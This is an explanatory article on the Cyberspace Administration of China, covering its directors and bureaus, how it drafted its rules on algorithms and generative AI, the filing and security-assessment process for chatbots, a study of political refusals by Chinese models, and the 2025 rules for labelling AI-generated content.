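# The Cyberspace Administration of China: its directors and its rules for generative AI

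## The office, its directors and their deputies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates and censors the Chinese internet. It writes rules on what websites and apps may show, orders app stores to take products down, fines companies and reviews how they handle data. Since 2023 it has also decided which generative AI services (chatbots and other systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) companies may offer to the public in China. Zhuang Rongwen has run the CAC since 2018. It is an office of both the Chinese state and the Chinese Communist Party, which affects how it makes rules and what a company can do when it disagrees with one.

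### A Party office with a state name

The State Council, China's cabinet, created the State Internet Information Office in May 2011 to coordinate the agencies that policed online content. The new office sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name of the Party's External Propaganda Office. Its first director, Wang Chen, also led those two bodies. In February 2014 the Party set up a leading group for cybersecurity, chaired by General Secretary Xi Jinping, and made the internet office its staff. That August the State Council gave the office authority over online content and enforcement. The office kept its Chinese name but became the Cyberspace Administration of China in English.

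In March 2018 the Party upgraded the leading group to a Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (the Commission). DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, written within weeks of the decision, argued that the change was more than cosmetic because a commission has more resources and bureaucratic power than a leading group.

The Commission's current chair is probably Cai Qi, but no official statement has confirmed this. Official reports named Xi as chair in April 2018. In March 2024 the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say* cited three unnamed official sources who said that Xi had handed the post to Cai, his chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership. Cai had reportedly taken charge in the first half of 2023. The account fits a period in which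 Xi was passing other duties to trusted deputies.

A State Council notice of 22 March 2018 described the CAC as a single institution with two nameplates that belongs among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, examined the consequences of this position in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security and on personal information, give the CAC statutory powers and tasks. But they refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", not to the CAC and *other* State Council departments, which suggests that the legislature did not count it as part of the government. The personal information law also refers to "CAC provisions" where a Chinese statute would normally say "departmental rules", the usual name for binding rules that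 a ministry issues. The CAC has published its rules as departmental rules since 2017, but Horsley could not settle whether they are departmental rules or a category of their own.

Companies obey the CAC and have little means of doing otherwise, as the case of the ride-hailing company DiDi showed. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, stopped the company from registering new users and soon ordered app stores in China to remove its apps. Nothing in the rules then in force clearly required a review of a foreign share sale. Eight days after opening the case, the CAC published draft rules that would require one. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

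A company that wanted to challenge such an order in court would have no clear way to do so. In 2022 the CAC's website offered two remedies, a complaint about breaches of Party discipline and a letter to the director's mailbox. The office's enforcement provisions, which cover online content, allow administrative appeals and lawsuits, but DigiChina found no case against the central CAC. In 2019 a Harbin court held that the city's internet office was not an administrative organ that could be sued. When the Shanghai office was sued a year later, it apparently did not dispute that it could be, and it won on other grounds. Two rulings on city offices are weak evidence of how a court would treat the national one, but they show that whether a citizen can sue a body of this kind was still unsettled eight years after the CAC was founded in 2011.

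Ministries often co-sign the CAC's rules. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator co-signed the first of its AI-related rules in 2021, although the CAC had published the draft alone. The CAC can also draw on its own technical bodies. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) lists the registry for Chinese internet addresses, the national computer emergency team and TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

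### Lu Wei, Xu Lin and Zhuang Rongwen

Every director has also been a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Lu Wei, who took over in April 2013, had spent much of his career at Xinhua, the state news agency, before he became a vice-mayor of Beijing and the city's propaganda chief. In August 2013 he met well-known bloggers and set out "seven bottom lines" that online speech must not cross: the law, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' lawful rights, public order, morality and truthfulness. In 2014 he argued for control by comparing the internet to a car, which nobody would take on the highway without brakes, according to The China Story's *Nailing Jello to a Wall*.

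Lu was also the only director to become a celebrity abroad. He toured Silicon Valley in December 2014, where Apple and eBay received him warmly and he met Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, which China blocks. On 29 June 2016, Xinhua reported in a few lines that Xu Lin would replace him, without explaining why (Hong Kong Free Press, 2016). Party investigators opened a corruption case against Lu in November 2017 and expelled him from the Party three months later, calling him "arbitrary and tyrannical" and accusing him of disloyalty and of building personal fame. In March 2019 a court in Ningbo sentenced him to 14 years in prison and fined him three million yuan for taking bribes worth about 32 million yuan, then nearly US$5 million.

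Xu Lin came from Shanghai. He began as a schoolteacher, served three years in Tibet, ran a state farming company and in 2007 became the youngest member of the city's Party standing committee. That year he also headed Shanghai's agricultural commission and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, worked directly under Xi Jinping, who was the city's Party secretary for seven months. He later ran the Pudong district and then Shanghai's propaganda department, and moved to the CAC as a deputy director in June 2015.

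Xu kept a lower public profile in his two years as director, but the office produced more regulation. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, and the CAC began to issue departmental rules, one of which kept private capital out of online newsgathering. In his last months the office also punished Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by algorithm. Xu left in July 2018 to direct the State Council Information Office and later ran the national broadcasting regulator. Since December 2022 he has been Party secretary of Guizhou, a poor south-western province that hosts many of the country's data centres.

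Zhuang Rongwen, born in Fujian in 1961, had the career that least obviously prepared him for the job of the three. He spent many years as an economic planning official in his home province, then moved to Beijing to work on overseas Chinese affairs. He handled overseas Chinese people's complaints about economic matters there, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing names new internet watchdog as China keeps door closed*. He joined the CAC as a deputy director in August 2015 and became director at the end of July 2018. Tozer (2018) described him in *Fortune* as a close associate of Xi, who had spent much of his own career in Fujian.

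Zhuang has now held the post for longer than Lu and Xu together. The two data laws of 2021, the DiDi case and all of the CAC's AI rules date from his term. The AI rules first covered recommendation algorithms (the software that picks what a user sees next), then synthetic media and generative AI. In *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an essay for the Party journal *Qiushi*, Zhuang (2026) wrote that the CAC's remit now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The journal introduced him as deputy head of the propaganda department, director of the Commission's office and director of the CAC, the same order official media used in 2022. He turned 65, the usual retirement age for a Chinese minister, in February 2026, and was still in office when the essay appeared on the CAC's site on 1 December.

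### The deputies and the bureaus

Chinese government agencies normally publish a document setting out their duties, structure and staffing. DigiChina found in 2022 that the only such information the CAC had released was the names and short biographies of its director and four deputies. The subjects listed here for each deputy are therefore inferences from what they sign and where they speak.

Wang Jingtao is the deputy most closely associated with AI safety and with cybersecurity in general. Wang signed *Accelerating the Modernization of the National Cybersecurity System and Capabilities* (2025), an article for the magazine *New Security*, as deputy director of both the Commission's office and the CAC, with the Party title first. Yang Jianwen speaks on legislation, and Wu Dong, the chief engineer, speaks on technical matters.

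The newest deputy director is Zhang Yongjun, whom the State Council appointed on 20 September 2026 to replace Niu Yibing, a deputy director since December 2020. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reports the change in one sentence and does not mention a portfolio. State Council notices cover only the state post, not the Party post that goes with it. DigiChina found in 2022 that the Party had announced each CAC leader's Party post before the State Council announced the state post.

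More than a dozen bureaus sit below the deputies and draft the rules. The final text of a rule does not name the bureau responsible, but the address for public comments on the draft is usually a good clue. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, used this address to trace the rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, and the draft on generative AI to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. The choice of bureau affects who is consulted, because bureau chiefs tend to call on experts they already know, and some prefer lawyers while others prefer engineers.

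### Who shaped the AI rules

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has made the most detailed study of how these rules came about. He broke the final texts of the first two into their provisions and traced each provision to its source, partly by interviewing people who had advised on the drafting. He found that few provisions originated in the director's office.

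The rule on recommendation algorithms began with Toutiao. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that his app needed no editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied within days that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website ran three attacks on such algorithms in three days, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The rule on synthetic media began with face-swapping. A video that put one actress's face on another went viral in February 2019, and a face-swap app called Zao topped the Chinese app store that August.

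In early 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under the industry ministry, to form a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies, universities and state researchers used the committee to draft standards and pledges. Late that year the CAC hastily issued two rules of its own, which addressed these technologies only vaguely. In December 2020 the Central Committee included both technologies in its list of internet matters that needed legislation over the following five years. Drafting the two full rules took most of 2021 and 2022.

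In the usual sequence Sheehan describes, the lead bureau consults outside specialists, sometimes more than a hundred for a single rule, and may ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to the ministries, then out for public comment. The ministries see the revised text again before some of them sign it.

Outside ideas entered the rules at each stage of drafting. The market regulator joined as a signatory to the algorithm rule, and a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared in the final version, most likely at the regulator's request. The provision protecting delivery riders from punishing schedules goes back to a magazine exposé of September 2020, according to advisers who worked on the draft and spoke to Sheehan. The exposé drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. The term "deep synthesis", which the second rule uses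 in place of "deepfake", came from a 2020 report by the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, which wanted a less alarming word. Adopting the term also led to a rule that reached well beyond face-swaps to text and image editing, which Tencent may not have intended. The origin of the public register of algorithms is less clear. A Chinese law professor had called for one in 2016, and during the consultations another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

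Lu Wei probably mattered a good deal to the office as its first director. Sheehan credits its quick rise to the period under this "charismatic (and later purged)" leader, and a new agency needs someone who can win authority from older ministries. Even so, the office's formal powers came from the Party's creation of the leading group and the State Council's grant of authority, both in 2014.

After Lu, the link between the director and policy weakens. When he left, after a year of mounting restrictions, ChinaFile's *Where Is China’s Internet Headed?* (2016) asked a panel of specialists what to expect. Nothing that followed looks much like a change of course by Xu. The legislature had published a first draft of the Cybersecurity Law in July 2015, while Lu was still director. The campaign against Toutiao began under Xu, but it started with Zhang Yiming's interview and the Party newspaper's reply,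 ten months after Xi had told official media that their surname must be "the Party".

Zhuang's term offers a better test, because policy changed sharply while the director stayed the same. According to Sheehan, the CAC left much to companies' self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and intervened far more from 2020 to 2022. All three directors served during the first period. The change came two years into Zhuang's term and coincided with a wider campaign against the big internet companies and with the Central Committee's list of December 2020. Policy changed again in 2023, still under Zhuang, when regulators responded to ChatGPT by writing a new rule within eight months of its release by OpenAI in November 2022.

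Xi and the top leadership seem to set the direction, and officials below them work out what it requires. Sheehan found no sign that Xi took part in writing the AI rules. Zhuang's *Qiushi* essay, for example, opens with a speech that Xi gave to the Politburo in November 2025 on governing the "online ecosystem" and presents the CAC's tasks as carrying out that speech.

Sheehan's evidence has its own bias, however. Most of the process happens in private, and the people willing to describe it to a foreign researcher are mostly advisers, who know what they contributed but may never have seen a director overrule a bureau. His study also does not cover the generative AI rule, which had the most at stake for the companies. The CAC also acted on its own initiative, spending 2017 to 2020 establishing itself as the regulator for algorithms and deepfakes and getting both onto the Central Committee's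 agenda. That campaign ran from Xu's term into Zhuang's, and neither director is likely to have left it entirely to subordinates. The generative AI draft later went to the cybersecurity bureau instead of the lawyers who had written the first two rules. That is the sort of decision a director would make, but the public record does not show who made it.

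## Filing algorithms and AI models with the regulator

The CAC controls AI services mainly through filing (*bei'an*). A company submits an algorithm or an AI service, and the CAC checks the submission and publishes a numbered entry. In principle, a licence gives a company permission to start an activity, while a filing tells the authority about something the company is already free to do. Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure, at a local office, for an app that calls a model someone else has already filed. To file a generative AI service, a company must also complete a security assessment by testing the training data and the model's answers and documenting the results.

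Scholars disagree about whether filing a chatbot still fits this description. The CAC first designed the procedure for recommendation algorithms, for which it required much less.

### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, cover more than recommendation. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation, lists five types: algorithms that generate or synthesise content, personalise what a user sees, rank and select items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. China Justice Observer, a legal website, cites as examples TikTok's video feed, the working hours set by the delivery platform Meituan and the prices shown by the travel site Ctrip. The list already included generative AI when the CAC published the provisions, eleven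 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

These services have to file only if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (the public-opinion test). The provisions define neither phrase, which leaves the CAC broad discretion. A news feed surely meets the test and the search box of a spare-parts catalogue presumably does not, but many services are less clear-cut.

A provider that meets the test must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish. If the papers are complete, the CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to grant the filing. Incomplete papers are the only ground for refusal stated in the rules. Once the filing is granted, the provider displays its filing number on its website or app.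 A company that fails to file and refuses to correct this risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a temporary halt to its content updates.

The provisions also give users some control, whether or not the service has to file. A provider must offer either results that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop them at once. Users can also delete the tags that the service has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give them an explanation.

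The CAC opened the public registry in August 2022 with thirty entries. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. For example, the entry for the trending list on Weibo, a microblogging site, describes a method that an outsider could have guessed. The algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

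The CAC sees more than the public does. Sheehan and Du read the registry's user manual, which contains screenshots of the forms that companies fill in. Companies have to name every data set they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and declare whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also upload a security self-assessment that the CAC does not publish. They do not appear to hand over code or give officials direct access to the algorithm. Officials might not have been able to make much use of such access. According to one report that Sheehan and Du cite, ByteDance employees used metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC.

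### The 2023 measures for generative AI

The rules on deep synthesis extended the registry to synthetic media. The Interim Measures for generative AI followed, taking effect on 15 August 2023. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English translation. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt, so a bank can run a model for its own staff without filing it.

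Providers must take their training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. Content must uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures prohibit, among other things, incitement to subversion or separatism, harm to the nation's image, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Providers bear responsibility as producers of online content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report it to the authorities.

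The CAC's draft of April 2023 required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, whereas the final text limits this duty to services that meet the public-opinion test (Library of Congress, 2023). The draft also required training data to be "true and accurate", according to a comparison by Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, while the final text requires only measures to improve the data. The change on training data probably helped providers more, because no company could vouch for the truth of a large part of the web, and the CAC still treats almost any chatbot open to the public as meeting the public-opinion test.

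### The security assessment and its standard

The details of how to carry out the assessment are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, rather than in the measures. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but this one exists partly to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade the CAC in some other way. Some of the companies that take the test helped to draft the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

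The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter for sensitive uses such as medical information. The list does not name dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons.

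The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the socialist values and discrimination categories needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 risks needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the rest.

Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that the model should refuse. The other contains questions that it should answer, and these must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A general-purpose chatbot therefore cannot pass by refusing all questions about China.

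| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
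| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can thus give a bad answer to 100 of 1,000 questions on these risks and still pass. That figure covers only the model's own output. The provider also needs filters around the model, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fast Chinese companies release new models and how hard they compete.

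### How a filing proceeds

The official texts only outline the procedure. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. It draws on interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points and said the procedure kept changing.

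A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If its product is generative and open to the public, it then makes a second, much harder filing. It files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this arrangement "dual filing", and it is still in place.

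For the second filing, the company runs its own tests and writes them up in a self-assessment report. It sends this to the provincial office with its user agreement, data annotation rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also sets up accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some sources told Bit Wise that provincial offices run tests themselves, while others said they only forward the papers to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. When the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing and the CAC adds it to a national list. The company and the regulator stay in contact after the launch.

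By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 190 filings in August 2024. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 611 by November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS.

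Registrations have lately grown faster than filings. Companies registered 68 apps in May and June 2026 (Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), 133 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026), and 224 in September and October. New filings rose only from 120 to 133 over the same three periods. Much of the recent growth therefore comes from apps built on models that have already been filed.

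### Hard cases

An app that calls a filed model over the internet is the simplest case. Its provider registers with the local office and displays the model's name and filing number.

It is harder to tell how the filing rules apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who runs one at home has nothing to file because they aren't offering a service to the public. A start-up that runs the same model on its own servers and opens it to the public does have to file, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina. Under the guide's criteria, registration is only for apps that directly use a filed model, and a company that has developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed a model must file. On this reading, a company that calls DeepSeek's own filed service only has to register, but one that hosts a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model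 has to file. The distinction makes sense if the CAC is judging the whole service, since whoever hosts a model can retrain it or remove its filters.

The measures cover services to the public in China, including those that foreign companies provide from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the draft measures existed, as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026).

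Apple filed through a Chinese subsidiary. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published its first list of AI services for smartphones. The seven entries included Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). ifeng's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026) reported that the Shanghai office announced on 9 November that Apple had also completed a filing for tablets and laptops. Apple opened some of the features to testers on 4 November and planned a general release in December.

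English-language reports, such as EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026), say that Apple "registered" its service, but the Chinese word means "filing". The consultancy's test also points to a filing, because the service runs on the device and Reuters reported in August that Apple had trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support. Otherwise, registration might have seemed enough, because the service also uses models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to a source quoted in The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with Chinas cyberspace regulator*.

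The November announcement also suggests that a filing covers a service only on particular kinds of device, and that a company cannot simply extend it to new kinds. The standard has special rules for models that run on a device, where the provider cannot monitor every exchange. The device must have its own keyword filter and keep safety logs, and the provider must update the filter whenever the device is online.

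### A licence in all but name?

Bit Wise cites two scholars who disagree about whether filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices rather than obtain a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice turned the process into something more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The CAC presents its approach as light. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen promised "inclusive and prudent" governance, a better filing process for large models and lower compliance costs.

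The legal texts support Zhang and the CAC. The generative AI measures require providers to follow the filing procedure in the 2022 provisions. Under those provisions, a company files after it has started its service, and the CAC can reject the filing only if the papers are incomplete. The measures also deal with permits in a separate article, which would be odd if a filing were itself a permit.

Actual practice supports Sheehan's view. Companies must file a public chatbot before launching it, and officials first test the model by asking it questions. In *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, the Wall Street Journal's Stu Woo (2025) compared the state to someone who dictates a dish's ingredients and then tastes it before anyone else may eat. Woo also reported that specialised agencies had sprung up to help companies pass the test. These agencies would have little business if filing were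 a formality.

Approval times should help settle the matter, but few figures have been published. The ordinary algorithm filing takes up to 40 working days, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, which adds that foreign-invested companies can find approval challenging. The CAC publishes only successes for the harder filing. Companies cannot formally fail it, because those that do not pass adjust their models and try again, some perhaps for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed a filing. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

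Apple's case is not strong evidence of regulatory delay, because it does not show how long the CAC spent on the company's filing. Apple's AI tools stayed out of China for nearly two years before the July filing, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. But Apple also needed Chinese suppliers for its models, and Huawei and Xiaomi appeared on the same first list of phone services.

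On balance, Sheehan's description fits public chatbots better, because officials can withhold a filing number until they are satisfied with the chatbot's answers. The large number of approvals is consistent with this, since an authority can issue many licences, but it does suggest that the CAC has not used the process to keep the market small. Zhang's description seems about right for ordinary algorithms and for apps that only need registration.

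### Political questions

Critics also argue that the process makes models censor themselves. Pan and Xu, two political scientists, tested this with 145 questions on Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, some in 2023 and some in 2025, and generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

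When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models with usable results. Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were completely wrong about 8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

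The training data may also be a cause, because Chinese censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet that a model trained on it may know little about these subjects. Training data can also affect models that the CAC has never tested. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media in training data influenced American models. Another paper, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, reported signs of censorship in every model it examined.

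Pan and Xu made two comparisons to separate these causes. First, they asked the questions in both Chinese and English, reasoning that if Chinese training data caused the refusals, the models would refuse more often in Chinese. The models did, but the gap between the two languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so training data may play a part but cannot explain the whole difference. Second, they compared answers to 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss openly. The Chinese models refused these far less often and came much closer to the American ones, which makes it unlikely that weak technology or different customers explain the whole gap.

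These comparisons are good evidence that Chinese companies restrict their models on purpose, but weaker evidence about the effect of filing. Chinese internet companies had to censor political content long before 2023 and would probably have restricted their chatbots anyway. ChatGLM is the only model compared that dates from before the measures, and it refused least of the four. But it is a single model, and its academic origins may explain its fewer refusals just as well. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

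The training data is also not fully separate from the rules, since the current standard directs companies to filter it and drop sources with too much forbidden content. According to the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, which Pan and Xu quote, Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

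## Labelling AI-generated content

A company that has filed its service must still label the content the service generates. Chinese rules require two labels, one that people can see or hear and one embedded in the file's data for software to read. The CAC first required both in its rules on deep synthesis and set out the details in 2025.

### The deep synthesis provisions

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) cover services that use algorithms to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Their examples include face swapping, voice imitation, music, restored pictures and question-and-answer dialogue, so the provisions covered chatbots from the start. Zhuang signed them with the ministers of industry and public security on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They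 took effect on 10 January 2023.

China regulated synthetic media first because the face-swapping video of February 2019 had already caused a public row. Two months later, according to Sheehan, a committee of the legislature proposed banning the use of technology to fake a person's likeness. That November, a CAC rule on online audio and video required conspicuous labels on false material made with deep learning. The 2022 provisions extended that duty when few people were worried about chatbots.

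Under the provisions, a service must attach a mark to everything it generates or edits, without hindering users, and keep logs. It must also add a conspicuous label if its output might confuse or mislead the public. This applies to chat and writing tools that imitate a person, synthetic voices, generated or altered faces and bodies, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or "significantly" alters content. Other services only have to offer users a way to add a label. Nobody may use technical means to delete, alter or conceal the mark or the label.

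Providers also have to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone or identity card number, and those that meet the public-opinion test have to file. The provisions did not specify the design of the marks. TC260, the standards committee, issued a guideline on tagging in August 2023, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported, but there was no binding format until 2025.

### The 2025 measures and the mandatory standard

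The CAC issued the labelling measures in March 2025 with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. They took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, which is mandatory, unlike the one for security assessments. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* argues that such a standard can matter more than the law to a company's compliance staff, because it specifies exactly what to do.

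The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) define the two marks. An explicit label is text, sound, graphics or the like that a provider adds to the content or to the interface and that users can clearly perceive. An implicit label is one that a provider adds by technical means to the data of the content's file and that users do not easily notice. Explicit labels are compulsory only for services that might mislead the public, as in the 2023 provisions. The standard sets out their form:

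| Content | Explicit label | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised", or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Images | The same words, at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side | Edge or corner |
| Sound | The same words spoken at normal speed, or "AI" in Morse code | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Video | The same words and minimum size as for images, for at least two seconds | Edge or corner of the opening picture |

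A chatbot can instead display a permanent notice beside its answers or elsewhere on the screen. But if users can download, copy or export the content, the resulting file must contain an explicit label.

In a standard high-definition video, which is 1,080 pixels high, the label's characters must be at least 54 pixels high. The two-second label is easy to read but brief, and anyone can remove it by trimming the opening. The CAC has proposed a stricter rule for digital humans, such as AI-animated presenters. The draft would require the words "digital human" to stay on screen the whole time, according to the CAC's magazine in November 2026.

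The implicit label goes into the file's metadata, the descriptive data at the head of the file. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture or sound itself. The CAC explained to reporters that watermarks in multimedia files and hidden marks in text are still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs.

### One video, from generation to posting

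If a user asks a Chinese video service for a clip of a flooded street, the service puts "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frame and adds several entries to the metadata. The entry "Label" has the value 1, meaning that AI made the content. Two others give the service's name or code and a unique number for the clip. Two more are for the platform that distributes the clip, and at first these repeat the service's own details. Two reserved entries can hold security data, such as a digital signature.

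The user then uploads the clip to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The platform reads the metadata, finds the value 1 and places a notice near the video telling viewers that it is AI-generated. It also writes its name or code into the file, along with the number it assigns to the clip.

If the platform finds no implicit label, it has less evidence and gives a weaker notice. When the user declares that the clip is AI-generated, the platform warns that it *may* be (value 2). When the user declares nothing but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI, it marks the clip as *suspected* AI content (value 3). Oddly, a clip can therefore get a weaker notice even if its maker declares that it is AI-generated or the words "AI-generated" appear in the corner.

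Platforms must also give users a way to declare AI content and remind them to do so. App stores have to ask whether a new app generates AI content and, if it does, check its labelling documents.

### Hard cases

A photograph lightly retouched with an AI service probably needs only an implicit label. The 2023 provisions count enhancing and restoring pictures as deep synthesis, but require a conspicuous label only if the result might mislead the public. Smoothing someone's skin seems unlikely to do that, but removing a bystander from a news photograph might. But the "Label" field in the metadata has no value for a real photograph with some AI editing. If the service enters 1, the platform will present the picture to viewers as AI-generated, as it would a complete fabrication.

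The provisions' examples don't include machine translation, but they do include "text style conversion", which is similar. Whether a translation needs an explicit label should depend on how people use it. A tool that shows a translation beside the original is unlikely to mislead readers, but a translated article under a reporter's name might. An implicit label is of little use here because it is in the document's metadata, which is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into a post.

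Metadata is also easy to lose from pictures and video. A screenshot does not carry over the original file's metadata, and software that converts or compresses a file may discard it. The standard's Chinese text gives an example of an optional signature, which can reveal that someone changed a label but cannot restore a deleted one. A watermark might survive a screenshot, but the rules do not require one. The ban on removing labels is also less clear than it was. The 2023 provisions prohibit any removal by technical means, while the 2025 measures prohibit "malicious" removal and the supply of tools for it. Someone who crops out a label while fitting a picture to a page presumably does not violate the 2025 measures, but the 2023 provisions still apply.

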